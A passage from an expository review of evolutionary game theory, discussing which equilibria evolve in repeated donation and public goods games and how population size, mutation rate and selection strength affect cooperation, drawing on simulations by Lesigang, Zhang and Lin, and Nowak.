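When a game has many equilibria, a population may reach some of them often and others hardly ever. Lesigang and colleagues studied this in the donation game with full cooperation, moderation and defection. They varied the benefit of full cooperation between 2.2 and 4 and kept the other payoffs from the earlier example. They ran 20 simulations of 100 million steps each and sorted the strategies that took over into the seven classes of equilibrium.

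Since random mutants don't meet the equilibrium conditions exactly, the analysis counted strategies that came close. Players could use actions outside the set for their class up to 5% of the time, and payoffs that should be equal could differ by up to 0.2. The results therefore show which kinds of behaviour were common, but not that the populations were exactly in equilibrium.

When the benefit of full cooperation was only slightly above the benefit of 2 from moderation, the class in which both players always moderate was the most common. As the benefit of full cooperation rose, the fully cooperative class became the most common. The other classes were rare, and the defecting class did not appear.

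These results depended on how easily mutation produces a strategy of a given class and how well that strategy then resists other mutants. To measure resistance, Lesigang and colleagues generated 100 exact equilibria from each class and exposed each to 100,000 random mutants. With a benefit of 3, mutants invaded the moderating equilibria least often. With a benefit of 3.5, full cooperation was much more common than moderation, even though mutants invaded both classes of equilibria about equally often. The difference can be explained by how easily mutation produces fully cooperative strategies.

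Suppose a random strategy answers one action with the same action. The table shows how often its other responses also satisfy the equilibrium conditions if all responses are equally likely.

| Action that both players keep using | Benefit 3 | Benefit 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 61% | 77% |
| Moderation | 34% | 26% |
| Defection | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A defecting strategy is an equilibrium only if it gives almost nothing in return for a contribution, and few random strategies are that unresponsive. A fully cooperative strategy is an equilibrium as long as it doesn't reward smaller contributions too well, and most random strategies meet that condition.

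Equalizers have as many free parameters as the classes with a single action, so their rarity probably comes from how easily mutants invade them. The classes with exactly two actions have fewer free parameters, which may be enough to make them rare.

Whether defection is absent depends on the payoffs, though. In a donation game with only two actions, the corresponding chances are k/b for defection and 1 − k/b for cooperation. They are 25% and 75% when r is 1.6, but 82% and 18% when r is 1.1. Lesigang and colleagues simulated benefits more than twice the cost of full cooperation, a range in which cooperative equilibria are easier to find.

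Sometimes a cooperative equilibrium exists, but mutation can't produce the strategies that form it. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-player example. When the ratio of benefit to cost is 1.2, none of the 65,536 pure strategies that respond to the previous two rounds can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, and populations limited to these strategies did not cooperate much.

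They added a single strategy with a running score. The score rises by one, up to a threshold, when both players take the same action. When their actions differ, it drops to zero if it was at the threshold, and otherwise falls by one, but never below zero. A player contributes only when the score is at the threshold, so after a defection both players defect for a number of rounds equal to the threshold. With these payoffs, the strategy is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least 5.

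Cooperation rose sharply once the threshold reached about 8. Short punishments failed, as expected from the condition, but meeting the condition was not enough for the strategy to succeed. This may be partly because mistakes weaken the incentive to cooperate.

### Larger populations and more mutation

The group simulations described above used populations of 100, and most assumed that a new mutant almost never appears before the previous one has taken over or died out. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) found that both choices can greatly increase defection in two-player games.

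In each generation of his simulations, every player chooses a random partner for a repeated game. Each player then switches to a random new strategy with probability μ. Otherwise, the player compares payoffs with another player and may copy that player's strategy. In a population of 1,000 with μ = 0.01, about ten new strategies appear per generation, so many strategies are present at once. Players respond to both their own and their partner's last moves, and their responses can be random.

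Nowak tested a donation game in which the cost is 95% of the benefit, which corresponds to a two-player public goods game with r of only about 1.03. He counted a population as entering a cooperative spell when its cooperation rate rose above 90%, and a defecting spell when the rate fell below 10%. He ran each combination of settings ten times, for 100 million generations each.

With very rare mutation and β = 10, periods of defection lasted about 270,000 generations on average in a population of 100 and about 80,000 in a population of 1,000. With a mutation rate of about 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations. Defection persists until there are enough players with strategies like tit-for-tat for them to benefit from meeting one another, and more mutation makes this happen sooner.

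The effect of mutation on cooperation depends on population size. More mutation always shortened cooperative spells in a population of 100, but some mutation lengthened them in a population of 1,000. At a mutation rate of 0.0003, spells in the larger population lasted about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. Cooperation usually breaks down because the population drifts towards too much forgiveness, and Nowak argues that this drift is slower in a large population with a variety of strategies.

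With β = 100 and 1,000 individuals, the population spent more than 90% of its time cooperating at any mutation rate from 0.0003 to 0.04. At higher rates, mutants arrived faster than selection could remove them, and the population stayed between cooperation and defection.

Larger populations cooperated more, even when the mutation rate stayed the same. When players remembered two rounds and the cost was again about 95% of the benefit, the median cooperation rate was 54% in a population of 100, 97% in one of 1,000 and 99% in one of 10,000. With one round of memory and a cost of 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500.

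The equilibria are the same in all these populations because they depend on the payoffs and the error rate, not on population size or mutation rate. In the game with a cost of 95%, ALLD is an equilibrium. Without errors, so is a generous tit-for-tat strategy that forgives at most 5% of defections. We therefore cannot predict from the equilibrium conditions whether a population will mostly defect or mostly cooperate in this game.

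This weakens a common conclusion from two-player simulations, that cooperation evolves only if its benefit is large compared with what a player gives up to cooperate. A simulation with 100 players and very rare mutation may show long periods of defection because mutation supplies too few alternatives. Larger populations would not necessarily defect for as long.

Nowak's result depends on how mutations are drawn and how strong selection is. In his main simulations, each response in a mutant strategy has a one-third chance of being almost certain cooperation and a one-third chance of being almost certain defection. When he drew all probabilities evenly instead, populations failed to reach the highest payoff in many games. Very strong selection also made it harder for populations to leave defection. With β = 10,000, a population of 100 never spent more than about 15% of its time cooperating,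 whatever the mutation rate.

The kind of mutation can matter as much as the rate. In earlier work that Nowak reviews, Julián García and Arne Traulsen compared mutants drawn from all pure strategies with one round of memory to mutants that changed individual instructions. The second, more restricted kind of mutation led to less cooperation.

Nobody has shown the same effect of population size and mutation in repeated public goods games with larger groups. Pinheiro and colleagues report that their results hold for a wide range of mutation rates, but they used high values of r, at which AoN does well anyway. Nowak also describes a public goods game with punishment, studied by Traulsen and colleagues, in which most players defect if mutation is rare and contributors prevail if it is common. That effect has a different cause: full cooperation is not stable in that game, and mutation keeps supplying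 players who punish defectors.

Groups might need larger populations or more mutation than pairs to end defection, since reciprocators may have to become more common in groups before an initiator can gain. The strategies available to players may matter too. In Nowak's simulations, populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation still did poorly in many games if players remembered one round and had to respond almost deterministically. Players in the main simulations of compulsory groups were under nearly the same restriction, so a larger population alone might not end defection at r = 1.4.
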